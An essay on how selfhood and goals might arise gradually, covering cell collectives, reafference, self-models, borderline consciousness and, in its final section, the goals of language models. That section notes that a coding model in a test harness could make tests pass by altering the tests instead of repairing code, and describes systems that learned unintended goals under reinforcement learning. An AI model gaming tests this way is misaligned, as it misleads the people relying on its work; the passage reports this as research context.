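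Groups of cells can also act as one without correcting anything. Patches of cells on the left and right of an embryo switch on different genes, which helps to put the heart on the correct side. If experimenters disturb earlier steps, a patch may take on the left or right identity at random, but all its cells take on the same one. If each of twenty cells took on an identity independently, with even odds, they would all match only about once in 500,000 trials, so the cells must be influencing one another. Such influence isn't enough to show a shared goal, since the atoms in a small region of iron also line up magnetically by influencing their neighbours. The frog's face is better evidence of a shared goal because it recovers from a disturbance.

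In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin uses this idea to explain cancer. Healthy cells exchange electrical signals through gap junctions, small channels between neighbours. A cell that loses these connections gets no information about what the rest of the organ needs. It then behaves as its single-celled ancestors did, multiplying and moving wherever conditions suit it. Levin argues that the self this cell works for has shrunk, though the cell is no more selfish than before. That self shrinks in space from an organ or a body to one cell, and in time from decades of maintenance to perhaps a year, after which the tumour may kill the body and itself.

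If Levin is right, changing the signals between cells should be enough to start or stop a cancer. Experiments on tadpoles support him. When researchers changed the voltage of one group of cells in genetically normal tadpoles, pigment cells began to behave like a spreading melanoma. In each tadpole, either all the pigment cells converted or none did. The opposite change in voltage stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours.

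These results are good evidence that communication matters, but not that each cell had a body-sized self to lose. By Levin's own test, the goal of maintaining an organ belongs to the tissue, not to any of its cells. So it would be more consistent to say that a cancer cell leaves a larger self, rather than that its own self shrinks. Teratomas are an intermediate case. These tumours can contain teeth, hair, skin and muscle in no workable arrangement, so their cells still cooperate to build tissues but not a body.

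A termite colony meets the same standard without a membrane around it. It builds a mound, explores its territory and repairs damage to the nest, although its queen gives no orders and each termite responds only to what is nearby. Dennett uses ant colonies, which are similar, to show that behaviour can look centrally controlled when it isn't. A colony can therefore be a self in the sense that it is bounded and pursues goals, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it represents itself as a colony.

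### Telling one's own effects from the world's

When someone's eyes turn to the right, the image of the room slides across her retinas just as it would if the room had moved to the left. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) points out that, for a body that can move, any change in a sensor's reading could likewise come from the body's own movement or from an outside event. Biologists call the sensory effects of an animal's own actions reafference, and those of outside events exafference.

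Many animals distinguish sensations they cause themselves from those with outside causes by using a corollary discharge, an internal signal that tracks what the animal is doing, such as a copy of a fly's turning command. A circuit uses this signal to predict the resulting sensation and subtracts the prediction from the sensory input. Whatever is left over probably came from outside. Pressing gently on the side of an open eye makes the room seem to jump because the brain sent no command to the eye muscles and so could not predict the movement.

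Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021) explain in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* that subtracting the command itself would not work. A fish feels water moving past it through a row of sensors called the lateral line, and it keeps gliding after its tail stops. Suppose one tail beat produces 10 units of flow past the fish, the fish keeps 80% of its speed from each moment to the next, and a passing predator adds 3 units at the third moment.

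| Moment | Command | Flow sensed | Sensed minus command | Sensed minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 |

A fish that subtracted only the command would mistake its own glide for a strong current, and the predator would barely stand out. The circuit has to allow for how the body coasts through water. Real fish seem to use a rougher method, in which the nervous system makes the sensors less sensitive during a swimming movement and can keep them that way during the glide.

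The prediction can also be wrong. If weed caught on its tail slows the fish, less water flows past than the circuit predicts, and the brain may attribute the difference to a current. By Fred Adams's standard, the predicted flow is a much better candidate for a representation than a bacterium's set point, because it is about the fish's own movement and further sensing could correct it.

An animal can also separate its own effects from the world's without predicting anything. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis dumerilii* swims by beating tiny hairs. Some of its flow sensors sit at the very front of its head, where its own swimming produces no flow, so they respond mainly to outside currents. Jékely and colleagues argue that reafference shaped animal bodies from early on and that corollary discharge evolved later. Nobody has yet found corollary discharge in sponges, jellyfish or comb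 jellies.

The term "body-self" here means the sensors, muscles and bodily form that together allow a many-celled animal to sense and act as a unit. This kind of selfhood comes in degrees. *Hydra* has several separate networks of nerve cells for different behaviours, but each network bends the same soft body, so its activity can affect the others. In colonial animals, the colony and its members share selfhood.

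Subtracting the predicted effects of a system's own actions from what it senses is not enough to produce a self in any rich sense. A heating controller could do this to detect an open window, by predicting how fast its own heat should warm the room and comparing that with the actual rate. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* argues that felt sensation needs a circuit of this kind, with at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and a third neuron between them. Even if it does, felt sensation must also need something else, unless the controller's equivalent of that circuit gives it feelings too.

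### Experiments on very small networks

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, simulated a network of 192 units to find out when a system that merely predicts its inputs begins to register its own effect on them. The network's world consisted of four fluctuating signals, whose next values it had to predict. Its "action" was a number that changed only the first signal.

Ye compared a network whose internal state set the action with a control in which random noise with matching statistics set it. When Ye disconnected the action, the first network recovered to 74.8% of its earlier accuracy and the control to 57.2%. Ye takes this as a sign that the first network had implicitly learned which changes it caused.

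In a related experiment, Ye trained both kinds of network to encode whether they were acting at that moment, which they did with 95.3% and 91.9% accuracy. Ye then removed the training signal and ran them for another 5,000 steps. The first stayed at 94.9%, but the control fell to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye concludes that a self-representation lasts only while it is useful for prediction. However, all the networks' parameters were frozen, so the encoding's usefulness could not have strengthened or weakened it during those steps. The difference must have come from the earlier training or from the networks' inputs and actions at the time. The experiment shows that one encoding was more robust than the other, but not that its usefulness preserved it.

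Ye's most interesting result concerns the recent past. A simple decoder tried to tell from the network's state whether an action had ended within the last 50 steps, and it detected only 12.3% of such moments. Stronger actions and a more complex decoder did not help much. Ye then gave the network one more input, a fading trace τ of the size of its recent actions a:

τ(t) = 0.95τ(t − 1) + 0.05|a(t)|

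Detection rose to 56.5%, and to 66.3% in a version that learned to perceive before it learned to act. Ye compares the trace to proprioception, the sense of one's own posture and movement. Ye concludes that a system can account for its own actions in its predictions without having a readable record of them.

That distinction is worth keeping, but the trace nearly provides the answer. After an action stops, the trace halves about every 14 steps and is still at 8% of its starting value after 50. The network therefore used a record of its actions that its designer had supplied, rather than developing its own. In the tests that gave 12.3% and 56.5%, random numbers also set the actions, so there was no command from the network to copy. Most of the figures come from a single run, and the network could not learn to detect when another agent had acted. The experiments clearly demonstrate that predicting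 well and representing oneself can occur separately, but they provide little evidence about how animals came to do both.

*From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* (Han, 2026) tests whether detecting one's own effects lastingly changes behaviour. Simulated agents could choose an action that was comfortable at first but harmful later. All the agents avoided it while they could consult a store of past episodes. After Han erased the store, agents in which self-caused events had also changed slower, more permanent parameters still avoided the harm in all 40 runs. Agents without these changes never did, although they detected their own effects equally well.

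Part of this result was inevitable, since an agent with no lasting changes has nothing to guide it once its memory is gone. In a more informative control, the agent's slow changes were switched on and it detected its own effects, but Han had shuffled the record of which agent each event belonged to. That agent also never avoided the harm after the erasure. Apparently, an agent has to credit consequences to the right agent to learn from them, which is a small-scale version of Levin's requirement that rewards and punishments act on the self as a whole.

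### Models of oneself

A self-model is much more than a prediction of what a tail beat will do, because it combines many such predictions into a lasting representation of one's body and its place in the world. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's *Being No One* (2003) presents the best-known theory of self-models. It uses them to explain why our limbs and thoughts seem to be ours, why we seem to stay the same person over time, and why we experience the world from a point of view. A person who has lost an arm may still feel it itching because her self-model still includes the arm. Since a self-model can be false in this way, it is clearly a representation.

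Metzinger denies that anyone has ever been or had a self. In his view, there are only self-models that the systems containing them cannot recognise as models. The whole organism is most naturally seen as the one making this mistake. But an organism that represents itself as one thing, and acts on that representation, is already a self in the sense of a system that models itself. Metzinger rejects an inner owner over and above the organism, which a gradualist doesn't need to defend.

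The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio gives feelings a larger role. His lowest level is the protoself, which represents the current state of the body. According to *The self and conscious experience*, it generates "primordial feelings", including a wordless sense of being alive. In a passage collected in *Damasios Terms* (2013), Damasio adds a core self, which arises when the brain relates the organism to an object, and an autobiographical self, which arises when the brain relates the organism to many remembered or expected objects. If a woman touches a hot pan, her protoself registers the state of her body, and her core self connects that state with the pan. Her autobiographical self connects the event with her memory of the last time and her plan to buy oven gloves.

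This sequence suits gradualism because it starts with the regulation of the body, but its first stage already includes feeling. According to the review *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, Damasio thinks feelings such as hunger and thirst appeared with nervous systems, when animals became able to feel their own homeostasis. Another review, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, points out that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux describes similar loops between the brain and the internal organs without mentioning feelings. If both can describe the same circuits, the circuits alone are not enough to establish when feeling began.

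The later stages also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. *Temporal depth in a coherent self and in depersonalization* reports Panksepp and Biven's view that a core self survives in cats that have lost their cortex and in children born with almost none. Their "core self" can feel raw hunger or distress without representing any object, so it is closer to Damasio's protoself. The evidence has to come from behaviour because neither the cats nor the children can describe what they feel. If Panksepp and Biven are right, a creature can have experiences with very little of what an autobiographical self requires.

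### The self as a character in a story

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) offers a different account of what humans add. He thinks a human self is an abstraction, like a chair's centre of gravity, which has no mass or colour and can't be found by taking the chair apart, but helps us predict when the chair will tip over. Unlike hermit crabs, people talk about themselves constantly. Listeners, including the speakers themselves, make sense of this talk by supposing that it all concerns one main character.

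Dennett argues that a story doesn't need a self to write it. He imagines an unthinking robot that rolls around the world and prints a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". If someone hits the robot with a bat, Gilbert soon gets hit in the novel. If someone shuts the robot in a cupboard, it prints a call for help. The robot has no author inside it, but readers have good reason to treat Gilbert as more than a character on paper.

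The analogy is weakest in explaining what the self does. A centre of gravity doesn't hold a chair up, but a woman may return a lost wallet because she thinks of herself as honest. Dennett partly allows for this when he compares the main character to a head of state, who speaks for the nation and also influences what it does next. But if the character influences behaviour, the story helps control the woman and is not just a convenient way for observers to describe her.

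Split-brain patients are a hard case for any of these accounts. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between their brain hemispheres, so the two no longer communicate normally. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues asked these patients to feel an object in a bag with the left hand and then name it. Touch signals from that hand go to the right hemisphere, but the left usually controls speech. Some patients got round this by, for example, pressing the point of a pencil into the palm. Pain signals reach both hemispheres, so the left could start guessing at sharp objects while the right signalled with a smile when a guess was close.

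If a self is defined by its goal, this looks like the work of one self, because both hemispheres contributed to a single task. If a self is whatever has access to the same information, there were two, at least until the guessing ended. The patients' own stories usually describe one self, since in everyday life they seem as unified as anyone else. Gazzaniga suspects that everyone's mind is a bundle of partly separate systems that work around one another's gaps, and Dennett agrees. That may be true, but the pencil trick is weak evidence for it, because the patients could have developed it after the operation removed the normal connection.

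### Memories that outlast a body

When a caterpillar turns into a moth, its brain is extensively remodelled to suit a body that flies, but experiments that Levin cites in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* indicate that some of the caterpillar's memories survive. If memory is what makes a self the same over time, the moth is the same self as the caterpillar, even though its limbs, food and way of moving are different.

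Flatworm experiments make memory seem less decisive in defining a self. If someone trains a flatworm and cuts it in two, the tail can grow a new brain and apparently still show the effects of the training. If the head keeps the memory too, there are now two worms with the same memory, and one can starve while the other eats. Researchers have also reported transferring memories between animals by transplanting brain tissue or molecules, but this doesn't turn the recipient into the donor. Something besides memory must distinguish the two worms, and the obvious candidate is the boundary that each maintains.

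A two-headed flatworm has one boundary and two brains. The voltage pattern that guides its regrowth belongs to the whole body, so by Levin's test the worm is one self when it regrows, though it may be two when it learns. An experimenter could check by training one head to avoid something and then testing the other. If only the trained head avoided it, the two counts would not conflict, because they would describe different activities.

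### Whether this makes too many selves

Counting selves by their goals quickly produces a crowd. The objection runs as follows:

1. Anything that pursues goals as a unit is a self.
2. Cells, organs and whole bodies all pursue goals as units.
3. So a person sitting alone in a room is accompanied by trillions of other selves.
4. But there is only one self in the room.

Levin rejects the last claim. In his view, selves are nested and overlapping, and they cooperate and compete with their neighbours and with the larger selves they belong to. For bounded goal-pursuers, this nesting is no stranger than a street lying within a town. It would be far more surprising if each of these selves had experiences, but having goals doesn't imply having experiences.

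A more awkward question is which collections of parts count as a unit. Suppose that two neighbouring rooms lose no heat to the outside, and that each has a device that can both heat and cool. One device is set to 18 °C and the other to 22 °C. Both respond to errors with strength k, and heat passes through the door between the rooms at a rate c for each degree of difference. The rooms settle on either side of 20 °C, with a difference of

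D = 4k/(k + 2c)

With the door shut, c is 0 and the difference is four degrees. The difference falls to two degrees when c is half of k, and to about 0.2 when c is ten times k. So as the door opens, two separate systems gradually come to behave almost like one, at a temperature neither dial is set to. This illustrates the reply that unity comes in degrees. Levin similarly holds that an inner self keeps its independence only to the extent that it restricts the flow of information from its neighbours.

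But 20 °C isn't a goal of the pair. One device is always cooling while the other heats, and if the second breaks down, both rooms go to 18 °C and nothing brings them back. By contrast, a newt's kidney tubules are normally eight to ten cells around, but when experimenters enlarge the cells, fewer of them form a tube of the same width. If the cells are large enough, a single one bends round to form the tube. Testing whether a group restores its end state when its parts change therefore excludes many accidental collections, however much their members exchange. Cells within organs and organs within bodies still pass, so a defender of this test has to accept nested selves.

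### What could have come a piece at a time

Any body that both senses and acts will have reafference, so it needs no special evolutionary step. The first correction for it could have been a single connection from a motor neuron that weakened a sensor's response, with more exact predictions developing later. A self-model can also develop in parts, and Dennett argues that each human acquires a narrative self gradually. A baby is ready to fend for herself much as a lobster is, but she has no narrative self yet, and she settles on one with much help from her family.

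Other ingredients are useless separately, like the parts of a feedback loop. In Han's model, an event's lasting effect on the agent is proportional to a product:

ownership × agency × salience

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Ownership is how much the agent attributes the event to itself, agency is how well the outcome matches what the agent predicted its action would do, and salience is how much the outcome matters to the agent. If any factor is zero, the event has no lasting effect.

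Ingredients that work only in combination can still have grown gradually. If three ingredients multiply together, the effect is a thousandth of its full size when each is at 0.1 and an eighth when each is at 0.5. An agent's ability to learn from its own actions would then have no first moment, but its early benefits would be so small that natural selection for it would have been weak. The ingredients would probably have needed other uses first. For instance, a fish that can tell its own wake from a predator's is more likely to survive, even if it never learns anything from the encounter.

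## Whether there can be borderline selves

Even if selfhood comes in degrees, as gradualists argue, there could still have been a first self. One person can have more money than another, but there is a sharp line between having some money and having none. Wealth also comes in degrees, but some people are neither rich nor not rich, and knowing more about their bank accounts would not settle the matter. Philosophers call such people borderline cases of "rich", and call a term vague if it allows borderline cases.

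Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, also distinguish indeterminate cases from intermediate ones. One of their examples uses global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to processes such as memory, planning and speech. Suppose a workspace of size 1,000 supports no subject of experience and one of size 2,000 supports exactly one. A workspace of size 1,500 might be an intermediate case that supports exactly half a subject, which is a strange but definite answer. Or it might be an indeterminate case, in which there is no fact about whether a subject is present. A creature with very dim experience would be neither, because it would definitely be a subject.

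### Borderline cases of functional selves

A bounded goal-pursuer can be a borderline case. When food runs out, thousands of *Dictyostelium* amoebae stream together over several hours and form a slug that crawls towards light. Thousands of goal-pursuers become one larger one, and partway through, no fact about the cells determines whether the larger one exists yet. Self-models have borderline cases too. A fish that predicts its own wake but keeps no lasting record of its body has part of what a self-model requires, and nobody has to decide whether that part is enough.

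These cases aren't troubling, because an observer who knew everything about the cells' signals or the fish's circuits would have nothing left to discover and would only have to choose a word. Opinion divides over subjects of experience, where it seems she would still have to discover whether anything hurts.

### The case for borderline subjects

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that some creatures or states are neither determinately conscious nor determinately not. Applied to evolution and embryos, the argument runs roughly as follows:

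1. The features on which experience depends change by tiny steps, both in evolution and as an embryo grows.
2. Each series begins with something that is not a subject and ends with a subject.
3. Any exact point for the first subject would be arbitrary.
4. So some creatures are neither determinately subjects nor determinately not.

Unlike Levin's argument that no line separates real cognition from apparent cognition, this one keeps clear cases at both ends.

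Most scientific theories of consciousness support the first premise. They tie experience to how widely the brain shares information, how flexibly an animal learns or how well it represents itself, and all of these come in degrees. A theorist could avoid borderline cases by setting exact limits, such as defining experience as brain activity between 39.1 and 40.2 cycles a second. But she would then have to explain why activity at 39.0 cycles a second is not experience.

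Opponents of the third premise can reply that smooth changes sometimes have abrupt effects, as when a circuit gains a second resting state or steadily cooling water freezes. Schwitzgebel answers that when water freezes, many of its properties change together. Researchers have found no comparable moment in the growth of a fetus, and no comparable gap between species. People waking from anaesthesia sometimes change quickly, but they also pass through in-between states. If experience jumps while memory, attention and behaviour hardly change, then experience seems to make little difference to what animals do. Freezing also takes time, so even a very fast transition in the brain would have an intermediate stage.

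This is a strong reply to anyone who says there can never be a borderline case, which is what defenders of a sharp line usually mean. It is less effective against the view that experience began sharply but in a tiny amount. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because a penny buys almost nothing. On this view, the first subject might have felt only a faint impulse to withdraw from something harmful, so we shouldn't expect a dramatic change in its behaviour.

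Schwitzgebel objects that no animal seems to be a plausible case of borderline consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. Snails and ants also have senses too rich for such minimal experience. The search for a simple enough case may end with the thermostat, which David Chalmers was willing to consider as a candidate for consciousness. However, the objection assumes that an animal's experience roughly matches what its senses can do. In humans, much visual processing happens without any experience, including the steps that turn signals from the retina into shapes. An ancestor of ours could therefore have had good eyes but only minimal experience.

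The third premise also requires "arbitrary" to mean more than "impossible for us to find". Some philosophers think that even "rich" has an exact threshold, to the penny, which nobody can know. Schwitzgebel answers them by asking instead whether "conscious" is more like "green" or like an electron's being in its lowest energy state. If it is like "green", whatever they say about the boundaries of green also applies to consciousness.

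### Trying to conceive of a case

The usual objection is that nobody can conceive of a creature between having some experience and having none. Schwitzgebel himself wrote in *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009) that he could picture someone gradually going bald but could not get his "head around this vagueness" in the case of consciousness. If we imagine a snail with the faintest possible sensation, we have imagined a conscious snail, and taking the sensation away leaves one with no experience. Simon makes the same point in *Vagueness and Zombies* by comparing consciousness to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives any light at all. He accepts that experience can be more or less intense but denies that it can be more or less true that a creature has it.

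Michael Antony turned this intuition into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). As Schwitzgebel presents it, understanding a vague concept requires being able to imagine a series of cases in which something changes gradually. For baldness, that is the number of hairs, but nothing seems to play this role for consciousness. Having a point of view can't, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. The number of connections in a brain can't either, because someone who believes in immaterial souls has the same concept of consciousness as a neuroscientist, so the concept doesn't imply that experience depends on brains.

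Simon claims that every borderline case has a description that shows any competent speaker why it is borderline, which he calls a positive characterisation. For example, a man's height of 5'10" shows why he is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of average European men. Simon then appeals to zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like us but have no experience. If zombies are conceivable, no physical description of a creature rules out that it is a zombie, so no physical description can show us that it is a borderline subject.

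Descriptions that mention experience do no better, according to Simon. Some just assert that a case is borderline. Others move the difficulty elsewhere, for example by describing a creature that feels either pain or nothing and saying it is vague which. The most tempting ones describe someone falling asleep, or listening to a sound that gets quieter until she no longer knows whether she hears it. Simon points out that these cases are compatible with an exact cut-off that we can't detect.

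The same problem arises in the laboratory. Schwitzgebel notes that people usually see an image shown for 200 milliseconds before another image masks it, and usually don't see one shown for 30. At durations in between, they are often unsure. This may be because there was no fact about whether they had the experience, or because they had a brief experience and couldn't report it reliably, and asking them again won't tell us which.

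### The unfair demand

Schwitzgebel replies that these arguments ask for something impossible. Imagining a borderline state from the inside means imagining what it is like to be in it, but if the state is borderline, there isn't determinately anything it is like. Someone who looks at a crowd through a filter that shows only definitely bald people will see no borderline cases, but shouldn't conclude that there are none. Similarly, nobody can count 3*i* sheep, but the mathematics of imaginary numbers is still consistent.

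Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* follows Thomas Nagel in distinguishing between imagining a state from the inside, by putting oneself into a similar state, and imagining it from the outside. Trying to imagine a borderline conscious state from the inside would at best produce an imagining that was itself only borderline conscious. Imagining one from the outside may be easy. If consciousness is a matter of information being ready to guide action, then imagining information that is only partly ready is imagining a borderline case.

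As Schwitzgebel acknowledges, this reply removes an obstacle to believing in borderline subjects but gives no reason to believe in them. His reason is that the physical basis of consciousness is gradual and the alternatives have problems. Antony and Simon could still point out that for other vague terms, some clear cases are closer to the border than others. One bald man may have a few more hairs than another, whereas a person in pain and a person half asleep both seem to be simply conscious. Schwitzgebel answers that a car and a bus are equally clear cases of "vehicle", even though a sheet of cardboard used as a sledge is a borderline one. That seems right, and it means that the lack of cases near the border in our own experience is weak evidence against borderline consciousness in snails.

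Simon's argument also establishes less than it may seem to. He ties vagueness to the rules for using words, and our rules for "conscious" may not cover some creatures. He allows that the term could be indeterminate without being vague in his sense, in which case there could still be creatures for which no fact settles whether they feel anything. He also allows that future concepts could reveal borderline cases we can't describe now.

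Something like this happened with life. Many people in the nineteenth century thought that a thing either had a vital force or lacked it. Biologists gave up that idea, and now few people mind calling a virus a borderline case of life. Tye rejects the comparison because we discovered that the vital force never existed, and he thinks it would be absurd to discover the same about experience. The review responds that experience could be real and our belief that it has a sharp boundary could still come from mistakenly thinking of it as non-physical. That is possible, but we came to accept borderline life because we could explain what living things do without a vital force. Nobody has yet explained why any brain process feels like something, so the comparison assumes an explanation that we don't have and may never find.

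### Putting experience at the bottom

In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argued that if our concept of a conscious state is correct and sharp, meaning that it allows no borderline cases, then the common versions of several leading theories are false. These include theories that identify experience with complex brain states or functions, and dualist theories that only correlate experience with those states or functions.

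Philip Goff's *Orthodox Property Dualism + the Linguistic Theory of Vagueness = Panpsychism* (2013) draws a more radical conclusion, that property dualists who think consciousness has no borderline cases must attribute it to every macroscopic object, including tables. Property dualists hold that experience is a non-physical property that appears in physical things according to laws of nature. Goff argues that if consciousness has no borderline cases and only some large objects have it, those laws must be so exact that slightly adjusting a single particle could decide whether an object is conscious. He finds this deeply implausible. If every such object is conscious, there is no need to draw an arbitrary line between embryos or early ancestors that have experience and those that don't.

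Even panpsychism, the view that experience is everywhere, may not avoid the choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. If single electrons have experience, we can still ask which collections of them do. If every collection does, however scattered, panpsychists have to accept an astronomical number of overlapping subjects inside each person. If only some do, panpsychists must decide whether the line between those collections and the rest is sharp.

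Tye tries to keep the advantages of both sides. According to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), he had earlier defended the view that consciousness has borderline cases, though not in detail. He now holds that one element of consciousness is fundamental and has no borderline cases. He marks this element with an asterisk to distinguish it from ordinary consciousness. In his view, it is a feeling with no content, and even the smallest particles have it. Larger things get it from their parts only when those parts form representations that are ready to guide action and thought. The representations supply the content, such as the redness of a tomato. A rock has no such representations, so it lacks the element even though its particles have it. Tye compares this with a play that lacks elegance although each of its acts is elegant.

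This explains why consciousness seems sharp and still leaves rocks without experience. But Tye admits that it can be vague whether some parts form the right kind of representation. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews therefore argues that he faces the objection he makes to everyone else. If the basic element passes to the whole at an exact point, that point looks arbitrary, and if it doesn't, there can be borderline subjects after all. Schwitzgebel adds that Tye introduces a new fundamental property because he trusts the conceivability test, when he could have questioned it.

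Simon makes one exception to his conclusion, for the view that experience depends on the hidden inner nature of physical things. He allows that if we ever grasped that nature, we might be able to describe borderline cases. Treating experience as physically fundamental could therefore make borderline subjects easier to conceive, which is the opposite of what Tye wants.

The view that experience doesn't exist is odd, and people who hold it still need a word for the difference between someone who is awake and someone in a deep coma. Schwitzgebel argues that the same question about borderline cases will arise for that word.

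Accepting borderline subjects also creates a problem. Deacon's test for a real goal was whether there is somebody for whom things go better or worse. For a borderline subject, that question would have no answer, however much we learned. A person deciding whether to boil a snail could know everything about its nervous system and still find that there was no fact about whether it would suffer. She would then need a way to weigh a harm that is neither present nor absent, which ordinary moral thinking doesn't provide.

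### Between one subject and two

The number of subjects may be indeterminate even when experience is definitely present. Schwitzgebel and Nelson define a subject narrowly, as a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the taste of cake and the warmth of tea in a single moment. They choose this sense because it makes indeterminacy hardest to establish. If "subject" meant a body or a chain of memories, borderline cases would be much easier to find.

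They imagine two aliens whose brains share a little tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. These seem to be two subjects. Now suppose they share a million experiences and only two are unshared, a green dot on the left and a red dot on the right. Each dot is experienced together with everything except the other dot. This looks like one slightly divided subject. If the first pair of brains slowly fused until they resembled the second, it would be odd if a single connection turned two subjects into one.

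Many philosophers would reject the example because they think that if A is experienced with B, and B with C, then A must be experienced with C. We can't imagine an exception from the inside, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson observe that to do so we would again have to imagine in a unified way something that isn't unified. Split-brain patients and twins with joined brains suggest that such cases might not be purely imaginary. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (2023), also by Schwitzgebel and Nelson, describes a fictional mind spread over many bodies that is not determinately one person or many. Some of its processes might then be neither one mind examining itself nor several minds communicating.

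### Parfit's spectrum

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers whether a person's continuity over time can have borderline cases. In his Combined Spectrum, scientists replace some proportion of his cells with new ones modelled on those of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. If they replace 1%, the person who wakes up is surely Parfit, but if they replace all of them, she is a copy of Garbo with none of his memories or traits. It is hard to believe that a few cells somewhere in between decide whether he survives. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range, the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer, even if we know everything that would happen.

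Each person along this spectrum could be wide awake and definitely a subject. So a self's continuity could come in degrees, with borderline cases, even if being a subject never does.

Ordinary lives show a weaker version of this. Suppose the thirty-year-old who pays into a pension keeps 98% of her memories, intentions and traits each year, and that the losses fall at random. By sixty-five she will have 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, of those she has now. Parfit distinguishes these direct connections, which fade, from the overlapping chain linking each year to the next, which may stay strong throughout. He thinks these relations are what matter in survival, and that it may be rational to care less about one's distant future because the direct connections are weaker.

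A critic can reply that a patient facing Parfit's operation wants to know whether she will feel the pain afterwards, and that this question seems to need a yes-or-no answer. Parfit answers that it would need one only if a person were something beyond her body, brain and experiences, such as a soul. The dispute resembles the one about the snail, because the critic again relies on being unable to imagine anything in between.

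### Why smooth function is not enough

People on most sides of this dispute could accept the same detailed biological account of an embryo's development and still disagree about how experience depends on what the brain does. If being a subject consists in having enough of some graded function, then gradual development will produce borderline subjects, just as gradual hair loss produces borderline cases of baldness. If a separate law of nature connects function with experience, that law could contain an exact threshold, even if the threshold looks arbitrary. If experience is fundamental, some of it may have existed before the embryo did anything.

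The problem also arises when function stays the same. Chalmers argues that a person's experience would survive the neuron-by-neuron replacement that Jaeger criticised. Otherwise it would have to vanish at a single replacement, or fade while she went on sincerely reporting vivid colours, and he finds both implausible. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, replies by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity is holistic, so that it can't be treated as a collection of independent parts. He considers both assumptions plausible but controversial. Together they suggest that experience could end by becoming indeterminate as a whole, without first growing dim or stopping at any exact replacement. The replacements could then produce a brain with no subject, even though it behaved exactly as the original did.

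## What this implies for the goals of artificial systems

A machine might pursue goals without feeling anything, so we can ask about its goals separately from its experience. The question is most pressing for language models, neural networks that learn to continue human text and that companies then train to answer questions and carry out tasks. Gradualists think human goals extend simpler control loops. If a language model's goals do too, there should be a simpler loop that they extend.

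### Finding the feedback loop

Training is the obvious place to look. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program measures the error in the network's output and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network has only one weight, which is also its output. If the output should be 20 and each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, a weight that starts at 0 goes to 4, then 7.2, then 9.76, and gradually approaches 20.

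Training is a feedback loop in which the training program acts as the thermostat and the network as the room. The program holds the target, measures the error and adjusts the network. A room doesn't acquire the goal of being at 20 °C because a thermostat keeps it there. Training also often stops before people use the network. If somebody changes the target from 20 to 15 the next day, a weight that was trained to 20 stays at 20. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) explains that Ross Ashby's homeostat, an early cybernetic machine, reconfigured itself at random whenever it left its viable range, so the process that corrected it, unlike a network's training program, was part of the machine.

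A trained language model has a loose feedback loop. It reads what it has already written before it adds the next word, so it can notice and correct mistakes in its working. Developers can create a tighter loop by putting the model inside what *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) calls a harness, a program that organises calls to the model, its use of tools and the flow of information. For example, a harness might have the model edit some code, run tests, read the failures and edit again until every test passes.

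Here the tests supply the reference, and the system easily meets Nagel's two conditions. It can start from many different faults, and it recovers if someone breaks the code halfway through. Its target is assigned, like the thermostat's, and a user can replace it with a single sentence. But the target doesn't specify the method. The model could make the tests pass by repairing the code or by altering the tests, and which it does depends on what it learned in training.

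### Training objectives and learned goals

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and the training program strengthens whatever led to reward. The system may still learn a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing system that other researchers rewarded for collecting a coin, but which learned to run to the right through the level instead.

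If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both habits get the same reward, so training can't favour the intended one. If the coin were out of the runner's path in one level out of a hundred, running right would get 1% less reward, a weak pressure that might still be enough over a long training run. Højmark and colleagues also mention a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

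Nobody could have predicted from the reward alone that the system would learn to run right. To discover such a goal, researchers have to move the coin and watch where the system goes, much as Adams and Dickinson had to put rats off their food to find out why the rats pressed the lever.

### Objections from biology

Some biologists would deny that the game-playing system has any goal of its own. Jaeger argues that an algorithm always acts on behalf of a person or organisation, because people supply its instructions, data and objective. In his view, agency depends on how a system is organised, not on its size, so a larger model would be no closer to it. Engineers also design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware, whereas in a cell the two are inseparable, because the cell needs enzymes to read its genes and needs its genes to make those enzymes.

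Jaeger accepts that a computer can imitate self-production. Researchers have long known how to produce such dynamics in cellular automata, grids of squares that change according to simple rules. But he doubts that any simulation could capture everything an organism can do, and he predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

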